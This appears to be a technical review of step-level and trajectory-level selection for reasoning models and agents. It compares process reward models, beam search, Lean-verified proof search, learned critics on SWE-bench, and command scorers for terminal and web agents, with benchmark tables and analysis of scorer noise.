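Gambit was more accurate than a majority vote among 256 complete solutions in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, which covered four mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions. It also generated 20% to 69% fewer tokens. The largest accuracy gain was on the 2024 HMMT competition, where the smallest model rose from 50.8% to 65.0%.

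Much of that gain didn't come from branching. A method that used the same scorer but dropped weak solutions without replacing them reached 61.7%. Across all 15 combinations, Gambit led this method by 0 to 3.3 points. Gambit also weights its final vote by score, while the majority vote counts every solution equally. Yang and colleagues don't report a score-weighted vote among 256 complete solutions, which would directly test Gambit against trajectory-level selection. Their results show that step scores can considerably reduce the computation a reasoning model uses, but not how much accuracy comes from using those scores before the solutions are complete.

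### An exact verdict on every step

Formal proof checking eliminates errors in judging whether a step is valid, but a valid step can still ruin a proof. Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. A proof advances by tactics, which are commands that solve the current goal or change it into other goals, and Lean accepts or rejects each one. The tactic *exfalso*, for example, replaces any goal with the task of deriving a contradiction. Lean accepts it, but if the assumptions are consistent, the proof can't be finished from there.

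In *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving*, Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025) used Lean's verdicts to train a model that proposes tactics. This tests the same kind of score, though in training rather than in selection during a proof. When they trained the model to prefer valid tactics to invalid ones, the share of valid tactics among its top eight proposals rose from 40.8% to 44.8%, but the share of theorems it proved fell from 52.8% to 50.9%. They suspect that the model learned to write longer tactics, which were more often valid but not more useful.

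They then rewarded tactics for reducing the number of open goals. An invalid tactic earned 0, and a valid one earned

2 ln(1 + e^(d/2)),

where d is the number of goals before the tactic minus the number after it. With this reward, 51.0% of the top proposals were valid and the model proved 53.2% of the theorems. The improvement over the original model is less than half a point, and the researchers changed the training algorithm along with the reward, so the reward may not deserve all the credit.

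Counting goals is still myopic. A proof by induction splits one goal into two, so it receives 0.95, even where induction is the only sensible approach, while *exfalso* leaves the number unchanged and receives 1.39. Rajaee and colleagues found that their model failed more often on theorems that needed more than one step, and suggested that looking further ahead in training could help.

*VERITAS* (2026) points out that most proof searches reduce Lean's messages to pass or fail and discard details such as which assumption had the wrong type or how far a goal had been simplified. Its system passes the full message to every stage of the search. In an attempt at Fermat's little theorem, Claude Haiku 5.5 cited a lemma that didn't exist. Lean's error message included the missing lemma's name, a retrieval program found a real lemma to replace it, and the proof succeeded.

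## Measurements of wider search

Learned scorers make mistakes that Lean doesn't, and a wider search creates more chances for those mistakes to determine the result. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) measured this effect by comparing step-level beam search with repeated sampling, which generates complete solutions independently. The comparison used two 7-billion-parameter base policies, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on MATH and the grade-school problems of GSM8K.

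One of their scorers was a value model, which estimated the chance of reaching the right answer from a partial solution. The other was a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd labels. Those labels came from rollouts, so the PRM's scores also reflect later steps, more than its name suggests. Yu and colleagues found noise and missing labels in the Math-Shepherd data, which may explain why the PRM did worse.

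For each partial solution in the beam, the search sampled eight next steps. With only one finished solution, it clearly beat repeated sampling. On GSM8K, PRM-guided search started more than 20 points ahead, but it was behind with 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points with 32. On MATH, value-guided search no longer led with four solutions. The table shows how many points search gained or lost relative to repeated sampling with DeepSeekMath at each MATH difficulty level.

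| MATH level | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

The comparison matches the number of finished solutions but not the computation. The search samples eight steps for each one it keeps, so a beam of 32 generates about as much text as 256 complete solutions, yet it did worse than 32 independent ones. The early lead also required generating eight times as much text as a single attempt.

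Yu and colleagues also kept the beam at eight and sampled more candidates at each step, which makes selection stronger without changing the number of finished solutions. The results didn't improve and sometimes got worse.

### Coverage and lost variety

These results measure coverage, which counts a problem as solved if any of a method's finished solutions is correct. This penalises a search for producing similar solutions. Suppose each independent attempt at a problem has a 5% chance of success, while a search produces 32 near-copies of one solution, which is correct on 75% of problems. Repeated sampling with 32 attempts would have 81% coverage, compared with 75% for the search. But a solution picked at random would be correct 5% of the time with repeated sampling and 75% of the time with the search.

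Yu and colleagues reply that coverage sets the upper limit on the accuracy of any final choice, and that the two are equal when a program can recognise a correct solution, as in formal proof. Without such a program, accuracy can fall far below coverage. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B on MATH, where coverage reached 98% with enough samples but the accuracy of a majority vote among the same samples stayed near 43%. The losses in the table therefore matter most where a reliable final check exists. Where there is no such check, they don't show that search would produce worse final answers.

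*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of variety directly. Its diversity score is 1 minus the average overlap in wording between two solutions to the same problem. On 100 MATH problems, independent samples scored 0.49 and solutions from beam search scored about 0.15. On 100 harder problems from OlympiadBench, the scores were 0.55 and about 0.17. The partial solutions in a beam often grow from the same early steps, so they share any mistakes in those steps.

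The lost variety reduced coverage only slightly in these small beams. Beam search covered 78 or 82 of the 100 MATH problems, depending on the scorer, and independent samples covered 80. Variety should matter more at the sizes where Yu and colleagues found large losses, because adding more near-copies of a wrong solution doesn't increase coverage.

### Where failed searches lost the answer

A search can fail because it never generated a good candidate or because it discarded one. To distinguish these cases, Yu and colleagues examined value-guided searches with a beam size of 8 and 64 candidates per step. They counted a candidate as valid if at least one rollout from it reached the right answer, out of 4 rollouts on GSM8K or 16 on MATH. Depending on the benchmark and model, 77% to 89% of the failed searches had discarded every valid candidate at some step.

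This definition of validity is loose. With 64 candidates and 16 rollouts each, every selection on MATH has 1,024 chances to produce a right answer. If each rollout had a 0.1% chance of success, at least one candidate would still count as valid 64% of the time. Some of these searches therefore had little chance of success even before the scorer chose a candidate.

In a second test, which doesn't require attributing failures to a cause, Yu and colleagues sampled up to 256 candidates for the first step alone. With more candidates, more problems had at least one valid first step, but the share of problems on which the scorer kept a valid one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. Larger beams narrowed the gap between the two shares but didn't close it.

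### The expected maximum of noisy scores

Dalal and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They consider a single selection among n candidates, only one of which is right. The right candidate's true quality is higher than the others' by Δ, and the scorer adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every score.

The chance that one draw of noise exceeds zσ falls roughly as exp(−z²/2). Among n − 1 wrong candidates, the largest noise is therefore typically near the z for which

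(n − 1) × exp(−z²/2) = 1,

so z = √(2 ln(n − 1)). The best-scoring wrong candidate gets a bonus of about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), while the right candidate has only one draw and gets no bonus on average. The bonus cancels the quality gap when Δ = σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), which rearranges to

n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

Dalal and colleagues treat this n as the largest useful pool size and expect larger pools to lower accuracy. In their experiments, a beam of width k generates k² candidates, so the widest useful beam is the square root of n, rounded down. The last column of the table adds the chance, calculated from the same assumptions, that the right candidate scores highest in a pool of 16.

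| Δ/σ | Largest useful pool | Widest useful beam | Right candidate wins among 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 3 | 1 | 26% |
| 2 | about 8 | 2 | 59% |
| 3 | about 91 | 9 | 87% |

Choosing at random from the pool of 16 would be right 6% of the time. Even at a ratio of 1, where the pool is five times the supposed limit, choosing the top score is four times as accurate.

Under these assumptions, this advantage over a random draw holds for any pool size. If Δ were zero, every candidate would have the same 1/n chance of scoring highest, and raising one candidate's quality can only increase its chance. Past the bound, the best wrong candidate's expected score exceeds the right candidate's, but selection still does no worse than a random draw.

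The right candidate is picked less often as the pool grows because the model includes only one right candidate, however large the pool is. At a ratio of 1, its chance of being picked falls from 63% among three candidates to 26% among 16, while the chance of drawing it at random falls from 33% to 6%. A base policy that gets a fixed share of steps right would put more right candidates in a larger pool, and they would benefit from lucky noise too.

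Iyengar derives an exact formula for that case. As the pool grows, the accuracy of picking the top-scoring candidate approaches the share of correct candidates among those with the highest possible scores. With equal Gaussian noise, each increase of σ in the score multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by exp(Δ/σ), so this share approaches 100% and accuracy keeps improving as the search widens.

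Noise does more damage when its extreme values are frequent, but not enough to explain a decline below the base policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if errors are independent of quality and extreme values are much more common in the errors than in quality, expected quality returns to the unselected average as selection gets stronger, but doesn't fall below it.

Wider search lowers accuracy only if the verifier's errors favour wrong candidates. Suppose half of the base policy's steps are right and score 0.8, 48% are wrong and score 0.4, and 2% are wrong but score 0.9. Choosing the top-scoring step from four candidates raises accuracy from 50% to 87%, but accuracy falls to 72% with 16 candidates and 27% with 64, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an overrated step.

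### What the beam-width tests measured

Dalal and colleagues tested their bound by running the previous section's comparison of PRM and confidence scores with beams of width 1 to 4. At width 4, the PRM raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points, while confidence scores did not improve accuracy for Qwen2.5 7B and lowered it for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

The losses are suggestive but uncertain. Llama's standard error rose from 1.3 points at width 1 to 3.4 at width 4, so its drop of 5.4 points is about one and a half standard errors if the two results are independent. All three models improved with the PRM, by about two standard errors each.

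Dalal and colleagues didn't measure Δ or σ, which they say aren't directly observable. Instead, they infer the ratio from whether search helped. Confidence scores gave no benefit, so they assign these scores a widest useful beam of 1. The PRM still helped at width 4, so they assign it a widest useful beam of at least 4. The formula can be made to fit these results, but the experiment doesn't test its predictions. The PRM's turning point, if it has one, lies beyond the widths they tried. A single run on one subject at width 4 already took about a week on one GPU.

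They also examined 25 biology questions that Mistral answered correctly at width 1 and incorrectly at width 4, and found that the wrong solutions had higher confidence scores. A search that maximises a score will normally find higher-scoring solutions, whether or not they are right, so this pattern alone doesn't show what caused the errors. A more useful warning sign is that the top two scores were often almost equal. The gap was less than 0.1 in 44% of 2,770 selections on biology questions, and in one of these a wrong candidate beat a right one by 0.009.

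### Errors that favour particular steps

Dalal and colleagues argue that the noise is independent because each candidate is sampled and scored separately. But a scorer that overrates an idea will overrate every candidate that uses it. Even different judges share such errors. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers in one MATH-500 test fooled at least six of eight language-model judges.

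Shared errors also weaken the protection a wider beam should provide. Joo and Klabjan point out that a beam loses every viable path only if enough bad candidates to fill it outrank all the good ones. With independent errors, a beam of eight would fail this way only if eight such errors occurred at once, but if the candidates are near-copies, one error can raise all eight above the good ones.

Fadeeva and colleagues describe a search in which a myopic score favoured trivial steps. The competition problem was to find how many of the numbers 2^xₙ − 1, counting from the first, can be prime, where x₁ = a and xₙ₊₁ = 2xₙ + 1. Beam search with a correctness score wrote out formulas for x₂, x₃, x₄ and so on, past x₂₀, and nearly every step scored 1.000. Each formula was correct, but none helped to solve the problem. In a successful solution, the steps that used facts about primes scored between 0.90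 and 0.99. The easy algebra deserved higher scores because it was more certain to be correct, but selecting steps by those scores led the search to trivial ones.

In the same study, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B attempted five sets of problems using beam search, with five solutions in the beam and five candidates for each. One scorer was a PRM that judged whether steps were correct. The other was the same PRM after further training on rollouts to predict the final result. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The search in the third row chose its answer by a vote among the finished solutions, while the other beam searches used the answer from the highest-scoring solution.

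| Method | MATH | OlympiadBench | ScienceQA | CommonsenseQA | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 70.6 | 33.6 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 44.2 |
| Beam, correctness score | 77.4 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 31.1 | 38.0 |
| Beam, correctness score, then vote | 78.4 | 41.1 | 62.1 | 46.7 | 56.6 |
| Beam, value score | 80.1 | 43.8 | 64.8 | 49.9 | 55.0 |
| 25 samples, score-weighted vote | 80.5 | 43.6 | 67.0 | 49.8 | 56.2 |

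On the three sets outside mathematics, beam search with the correctness score did worse than a single unselected sample. Equal, independent noise can't produce this result. The value score beat a single sample on all five sets, although it too was trained only on mathematics problems. Because the search, the base policy and the scorer's starting point were the same for both scores, this is unusually direct evidence that it matters whether a score accounts for later steps.

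However, the vote recovered all of the loss on the three non-mathematical sets, so the beams did contain useful answers. Much of the loss came from using the correctness score to choose the final solution, possibly because a solution full of trivial steps can earn the top score without reaching an answer. The vote excludes such solutions.

Fadeeva and colleagues also widened the search on 100 problems from each of three datasets. Beam search stayed competitive on MATH, which is in-domain for the PRM. With the correctness score, accuracy started to fall at a width of about five on OlympiadBench and three on ScienceQA.

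### Scoring less often

If each selection can introduce an error, fewer selections might help. Suppose 2% of a scorer's selections ruin the solution. A solution that depends on 40 selections then has a 45% chance of avoiding such an error, and one that depends on 10 has an 82% chance. However, making fewer selections also leaves the base policy's mistakes unchecked for longer.

In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off with a search that selects among candidates every g steps. The search samples several candidates for one step, keeps the best ones, and lets the base policy extend each of them by g − 1 steps without selection. With g = 1, this is ordinary beam search. As g approaches the length of a solution, the search becomes much like best-of-N.

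With B candidates per selection, the search generates

(g − 1 + B) / g

steps for every step it keeps, and scores B/g candidates. For B = 4, selecting at every step means generating four steps and scoring four candidates per step kept. Selecting at every fourth step reduces these to 1.75 and 1. Most of the savings in the experiments came from generating fewer candidates, not from running the scorer less often.

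The best interval between selections depended on the base policy. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a small scorer, selecting at every third step reached about 88% on MATH-500, which roughly matched the accuracy of ordinary beam search and used a quarter of the computation. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a larger scorer did best when selecting at every second step. Llama 3.2 3B, which had no special mathematics training, needed selection at every step on the MATH problems. Apparently, a policy that can write several good steps in a row gains less from frequent selection.

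Difficulty had a less consistent effect. Within MATH, selections had to be closer together for harder problems. But on AIME, which is harder still, longer intervals often worked better with medium and large budgets. Chen and colleagues suggest that broader exploration may help more on AIME, or that the scorer may judge individual steps less reliably there.

They then chose g separately for each difficulty level, using 250 validation problems. With a budget of 64 solutions, this method scored 90.1% on MATH-500, compared with 87.0% for beam search and 87.6% for best-of-N, and used about half the computation of either. The method needs difficulty labels, which ordinary questions don't have. A diverse beam search that still selected at every step scored 89.2%, so keeping more variety may be enough to get much of the accuracy gain over ordinary beam search. The clearer benefit of selecting less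 often is that it saves computation.

### Relying less on the score

Yu and colleagues tried two simple remedies. The first draws the survivors at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to survive. A temperature controls how much the scores matter. They measured how often the search kept at least one valid candidate when one existed, compared with always keeping the top eight of 64:

| Problems | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 10 |
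|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +1.6 | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| MATH | +2.8 | +5.4 | +6.1 |
| MATH level 4, unseen in training | +8.7 | +11.8 | +11.2 |
| MATH level 5, unseen in training | +5.3 | +10.3 | +11.2 |

At a temperature of 10, the scores hardly affect which candidates survive. If they lie between 0 and 1, the best possible candidate is only about 11% more likely to survive than the worst. Selection was therefore nearly random, yet it kept a valid path more often than choosing the scorer's top eight did. This is plausible because the measure requires only one valid survivor and random choices are varied. If six of the 64 candidates are valid, a random eight will include at least one 57% of the time. The other survivors may all be wrong, so a higher chance of keeping one valid path doesn't guarantee a better final answer.

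The second remedy completes each candidate once and scores the finished solution with the same scorer. Using only this later score raised the share of successful selections by 1.7 to 6.0 points. Mixing it equally with the original score helped less, and on MATH the mix did slightly worse than the original score alone. Finished solutions give the scorer more to evaluate, but completing 64 of them at every step takes a lot of compute.

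Other researchers have tested random selection on final answers. *Rollout Roulette* (2025) chooses which partial solutions to copy using particle filtering, a form of sequential Monte Carlo, which can still lose variety early. In *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that a PRM gave partial solutions of 1,000 tokens much higher scores than their chance of success justified. The filter then made most of its copies from a few solutions before there was good evidence for them.

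The method flattens the weights during the first half of the search whenever a few solutions dominate. Averaged over budgets of 2 to 32 solutions, it raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 19.8% to 25.1% on the 2025 AIME but lowered it from 21.6% to 21.0% on the 2024 AIME. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points on either test. Adding one step of lookahead further improved the average for two smaller models on both tests, but required generating an extra step for each partial solution.

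Diverse beam search keeps candidates varied by dividing them into groups, so one overrated partial solution can't displace the alternatives in all of them. *ETS* (2025) reports that diverse beam search is more accurate than ordinary beam search at large widths, but its solutions share fewer early steps, so the search can reuse less computation.

Fadeeva and colleagues' method samples one candidate step at a time and accepts it with a probability equal to its score raised to a power. With a power of 10, a step that scores 0.99 has a 90% chance of acceptance, and one that scores 0.9 has a 35% chance. After five rejections, the method picks one of the rejected steps at random, favoring those with higher scores. It generates five solutions independently, so they don't compete for places in a beam, and takes a majority vote.

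With the correctness and value scores multiplied, this method averaged 63.1% over the five problem sets, while a score-weighted vote among 25 independent samples averaged 59.4% with nearly the same amount of generated text. With the correctness score alone, the method averaged 61.8%. In an ordinary beam search, the same myopic score averaged 46.0% when it was also used to choose the final solution and 57.0% when the answer was chosen by a vote among the solutions.

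## Benchmark results for agents that select each action

Each command an agent runs changes the files, processes or accounts that the next command will work on, so a search usually can't copy a half-finished repair and continue it in eight different ways, as it can with a half-finished mathematical solution.

Zainullina and colleagues call an environment non-serializable if actions change its state in place and no program can save that state at an arbitrary point and reload it later. In such an environment, an agent can't undo a command or compare the results of two commands run from the same state. This rules out Monte Carlo tree search and any beam search or lookahead that has to run several commands from one state. Step-level and trajectory-level selection are still possible.

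The limit is stricter for some tasks than for others. Saved copies of a software container are unreliable, but an earlier system, SWE-Search, restored only the files and still benefited from tree search. Zainullina and colleagues expect restoring only the files to fail where timing or outside systems matter. *LEAP* (2026), a method for making agents more efficient, runs proposed tool calls in a copy of the environment and adopts the copy if a larger model would have made the same calls.

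Copies don't help when an action affects the outside world. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that makes eight attempts to book a non-refundable plane ticket. If a scorer picks the best attempt afterwards, someone still has to pay for the others. A model can instead predict an action's result. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes one that writes an imagined test report for each candidate patch before any real tests run. The quality of the choice then depends on how accurate the predictions are.

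### A critic trained on 80,000 attempts

Zainullina and colleagues tested both kinds of selection on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects with hidden tests to check the repairs. For most experiments, they used 50 randomly chosen issues and repeated each run ten times.

The researchers first built the base policy from Qwen2.5-72B. They had it attempt 6,500 other issues, fine-tuned it on some of its successes, and had the improved model try again. Several rounds produced 80,000 trajectories, including failures, which they used to train a critic to score the agent's progress. The critic started from Llama 3.1 70B and learned to output one number after each agent turn as an estimate of Q. Its prompt named the version of the policy that produced the trajectory, since Q depends on which version continues the task.

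The simplest target for training the critic at each turn is the final result, 1 or 0. This target is noisy because a useful command gets a 0 if the agent ruins the repair later. The critic's own estimate at the next turn is a steadier target, but it passes on the critic's errors. TD(λ), a standard method, blends the two, using only the next estimate at λ = 0 and only the final result at λ = 1. The best agent used a critic trained with λ = 0.7.

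The table shows the percentage of the 50 issues each agent solved. If an agent stopped without submitting a repair, it could start again up to ten times.

| Selection | Qwen-based agent | GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Step-level, 4 candidates | 32.4 | 29.2 |
| Trajectory-level, 5 runs | 32.3 | 34.0 |
| Trajectory-level, 10 runs | 37.6 | – |
| Both, 5 runs | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Both, 10 runs | 44.1 | – |

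For the Qwen-based agent, choosing among four commands at each step worked as well as choosing among five complete runs. The two methods also worked well together. Step-level selection raised the share of issues that the agent solved at least once in 15 attempts from 54% to 62%, so more issues had a correct run available for the final choice. Wide beam searches in mathematics lowered coverage, but here each run was independent and the critic compared only a few candidates at a time.

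The standard errors for the step-level results are about one point for the Qwen-based agent, but they reflect repeated runs on the same 50 issues. A different 50 could change all the figures by several points. On the full set of 500, with eight candidates per step and 15 runs, the Qwen-based agent solved 40.8%, a record for open-weight models in 2025. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, have since measured 75.5% on the same set for the model MiniMax-M2.7 with no selection at all, but the older results are still useful for comparing methods.

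In an experiment that bears directly on myopia, the researchers varied the critic's discount factor γ. A success t steps away counts for γᵗ. Suppose that submitting a repair now succeeds 40% of the time, while testing it first takes five more steps and raises the chance to 60%. With γ = 0.9, testing is worth 0.6 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.35, which is less than 0.4, so the agent submits at once. With γ = 0.99, testing is worth about 0.57, so the agent tests first. In the experiment, success rates rose and trajectories got longer as γ approached 1. The researchers read the trajectories and found that critics with a higher γ kept the agent from skipping steps such as reproducing the bug or testing the fix.

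Selection raised the critic's average scores for failing trajectories, a mild form of over-optimisation, and the gains levelled off at eight candidates. Larger critics helped more. Without restarts, the agent solved 16.2% of the issues on its own, 20 to 21% with critics of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and 26.8% with the 70-billion-parameter critic. Even the small critics helped, probably because they had learned from the results of real attempts.

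### Three ways to compare eight commands

Few developers have 80,000 labelled attempts, so it would be convenient if a language model could judge commands without special training. Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Harness*, tested this with TMAX-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model trained for terminal work. It attempted 98 tasks three times each, and a typical task took about 21 steps. At every step it proposed eight commands, and a scorer picked one from the task description, the history and the commands themselves. The researchers compared three ways of asking for that choice:

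- In a list comparison, the scorer sees all eight commands at once and names the best, as the selector of Bhandari and colleagues does. This takes one call to the scorer.
- With separate scores, it rates each command from 0 to 10 without seeing the others, which takes eight calls.
- In pair comparisons, it sees two commands, predicts the effect of each, rates both from 1 to 10 and names a winner. Comparing every pair would take 28 calls.

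To save calls, the program chooses which pairs to compare using a tournament from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026). It arranges the commands in a random ring and compares each with its two neighbours. It then compares the four leaders with one another and with the rest, skipping pairs it has already compared, for a total of 22 to 25 comparisons. The saving is small with eight commands but grows quickly with larger pools. A win counts in proportion to the difference between the two ratings, so a 9 to 3 win counts six times as much as a 6 to 5 win.

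| Scorer | Comparison | Scorer calls per step | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 50.0% |
| None (runs the first valid command of eight) | – | 0 | 49.7% |
| TMAX-9B | List | 1 | 51.0% |
| TMAX-9B | Separate scores | 8 | 52.4% |
| TMAX-9B | Pairs | 22–25 | 54.8% |
| TMAX-9B, trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons | Pairs | 22–25 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | List | 1 | 68.0% |

The second row is a useful control. It shows that avoiding malformed commands doesn't explain the gains.

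The differences among the untrained TMAX-9B scorers are small. The agent succeeded in 11 more of the 294 runs with pair comparisons than with list comparisons. Pair comparisons raised the success rate by 4.8 points over no selection, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.7 to 10.2. The trained scorer's gain of 7.1 points is clearer because its interval, from 1.4 to 12.9, excludes zero. Kang and colleagues also tried untrained pair comparisons in seven other combinations of model, benchmark and agent program. The success rate rose by 1.3 to 5.6 points in six of them and stayed the same in the seventh. A model's judgement of its own commands therefore seems to help a little.

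The scorer wrote about 126,000 tokens over a whole run when it compared actions in pairs, versus 7,000 when it scored them separately and 600 when it compared them in a list. Much of this writing may be unnecessary. When the scorer answered each pairwise comparison with a single letter, the TMAX-9B agent's success rose slightly, to 56.1% without training and 59.2% with it, and the total cost fell by a fifth to a quarter. Longer written reasoning therefore can't explain why pairs beat the list, although the scorer still made many more judgements with pairs. However, single-letter answers lowered success for the 4- and 27-billion-parameter versions of the model. Sampling five judgements for each pair reduced success with the trained 9B scorer to 53.4% and produced five times the output.

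### What the stronger scorer contributes

Replacing the scorer produced by far the largest improvement. Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the scorer raised success from 51.0% to 68.0%, with the same list comparison and eight candidates. Kang and colleagues conclude that TMAX-9B already proposes useful commands and that a capable scorer can find them. In a sense this must be right, because TMAX-9B proposed every command that ran.

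But a stronger scorer also supplies knowledge about how to do the task. A chess beginner who suggests eight moves each turn and lets a grandmaster pick one will play far above a beginner's level. Each choice among eight options can convey up to three bits, so GPT-5.6 Sol can supply up to 63 bits of guidance over 21 steps. That is enough to determine the whole approach to a task, as long as TMAX-9B occasionally proposes the right step.

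The 18-point gain divides roughly into three parts. TMAX-9B's own pair comparisons account for 4.8 points, training on about 118,000 comparisons by GPT-5.6 Sol added 2.4, and the other 10.9 appeared only when GPT-5.6 Sol scored the commands itself. By this count, about a quarter of the gain needed no outside knowledge. That share is uncertain because GPT-5.6 Sol judged commands only as a list and might have done better with pairs.

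Kang and colleagues don't report how many tasks GPT-5.6 Sol would solve on its own. If it solved 90%, letting it choose TMAX-9B's commands would close less than half of the gap between the two models. The 27-billion-parameter TMAX model solved 71.1% without selection, slightly more than TMAX-9B did with GPT-5.6 Sol choosing its commands. For someone who can run a stronger model as the agent, having it select a weaker model's commands may not be the best use of it.

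A scorer doesn't always have to be stronger than the agent. The Llama-based critic improved GPT-4o, although it was trained on the results of 80,000 attempts by other policies and no GPT-4o trajectories. Kwok and colleagues used an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to choose among five finished runs by GPT-5.5, which raised success on a terminal benchmark from 83.1% to 86.5%, a gain of about three tasks. However, judging a finished run is easier than judging a command in advance, because the transcript shows what each command did.

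### Less agreement at later turns

Kang and colleagues compared the scorers on stored trajectories from 21 tasks held out of training. TMAX-9B and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the same command first in 38.5% of states before training and 57.8% after. A random choice among eight different commands would agree about 12.5% of the time.

The trained scorer agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol 68.1% of the time in the first four turns but only 54.1% in turns 17 to 32. Testing a scorer mainly on the openings of tasks can therefore overestimate its agreement over full runs. The drop doesn't prove that the scorer's choices become worse, because agreement isn't the same as being right. Runs that reach turn 17 also tend to be harder, and late candidates may be so similar in value that choosing a different one makes little difference. But agreement could be even lower when an agent follows the scorer's choices, because it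 may reach states that are rare in stored trajectories.

Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reviewed the disagreements and judged 1,810 of them to be clear errors by the trained scorer. Two thirds of these errors concerned what a command would do or whether it could run in the current environment. In one case, the agent had to leave a web server running on port 9090. One candidate command was meant to stop every process whose command line contained "9090" and then start the server. Its own command line contained "9090", so it could have killed its own process before starting the server. The scorer gave this command 7 and the safer alternative 5.

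Errors like this concern a command's immediate effect rather than its distant consequences. A scorer that can't predict that effect has little chance of estimating the command's value, and looking further ahead would start from a wrong prediction.

Other errors do look myopic. In a run with the 27-billion-parameter model, the task description gave a rule for choosing names, but its worked example contradicted the rule. Some candidate commands inspected the conflict, while another rewrote the program using a guess about what the example meant. The scorer preferred the rewrite by 8 to 3 over one inspection and by 6 to 2 over another, and the finished program failed the test of the naming rule. The scorer's instructions probably contributed by favoring commands that move the work toward completion over those that "only produce more observations". Such an instruction can stop an agent from checking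 endlessly, but it also makes the scorer undervalue a check that would prevent a bad edit.

### Combining steps and complete runs

Kang and colleagues also combined the two kinds of selection. Each agent made three complete runs, with or without step-level selection, and TMAX-9B then chose one of the results.

| Step-level scorer | One run | Best of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 55.1% |
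| TMAX-9B, untrained | 54.8% | 61.2% |
| TMAX-9B, trained | 57.1% | 66.3% |

Step-level selection improved the runs, and choosing one run at the end then gave better results than the average run. With the trained scorer, the agent solved 75.5% of tasks at least once in three runs, compared with 69.4% without selection.

Choosing among seven ordinary runs reached 59.2% and cost more than the best combination in the table. The comparison is a little unfair to ordinary runs because the trained scorer had learned from GPT-5.6 Sol. The untrained combination reached 61.2%, solving only two more of the 98 tasks than seven ordinary runs. The case for combining the methods without outside knowledge is therefore stronger on cost than on accuracy.

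The final choice among runs can also lower the success rate. The 4-billion-parameter agent solved 38.8% of tasks in single runs but 34.7% when the same model chose among three runs. With trained step-level selection, the figure for three runs was 46.9%.

### Research questions

Trying several candidate steps is safer for agents that answer questions from the web, because reading a page rarely changes anything. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents*, tested an agent based on GPT-4.1 on the 165 questions of GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and work with files. Their judge was given the result of each candidate step, so it didn't have to predict the result as a terminal scorer does. All the searches considered four candidates at a time, and the beam searches kept two.

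| Method | All questions | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 55.8% | 26.9% |
| Step-level selection | 58.8% | 38.5% |
| Beam search | 57.0% | 34.6% |
| Diverse beam search | 55.8% | 26.9% |
| Trajectory-level selection | 63.0% | 30.8% |

The agent answered 12 more questions with trajectory-level selection than it did alone, and five more with step-level selection. Zhu and colleagues emphasise that step-level selection did best on the hardest questions, but there were only 26 of these, and it beat trajectory-level selection by two. They report no repeated runs or error bars, so only the gain from trajectory-level selection is large enough to take seriously, and even that is uncertain.

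The judge's task mattered about as much as the search method. Asking the judge to pick from a list gave better results than asking for separate scores, by 2.4 points for step-level selection, 3.0 for beam search and 4.9 for diverse beam search. With separate scores, both beam searches did worse than the agent alone. Kang and colleagues found that separate scores did slightly better when TMAX-9B was the scorer. This may be because a small model struggles to compare eight commands at once, while a stronger judge can handle four, but the differences in both directions are small enough to be chance.

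### A scorer for web navigation

Kim and colleagues trained their scorer, Web-Shepherd, for websites where a wrong click can have lasting effects. It first turns the user's request into a checklist of subgoals, such as finding a product and applying a filter. For each candidate action, it then estimates the probability that each subgoal is complete or in progress. The score is the average over the checklist of

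P(complete) + ½ P(in progress).

This measures visible progress, not the agent's chance of finishing. The training data came from people carrying out web tasks and paired about 40,000 of their actions with worse alternatives.

The test used 165 tasks on simulated websites, with five candidate actions at each step. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed. The scorers in the last two rows used checklists.

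| Scorer | GPT-4o-mini agent | GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 15.8 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.2 | 26.7 |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 34.6 | 39.4 |

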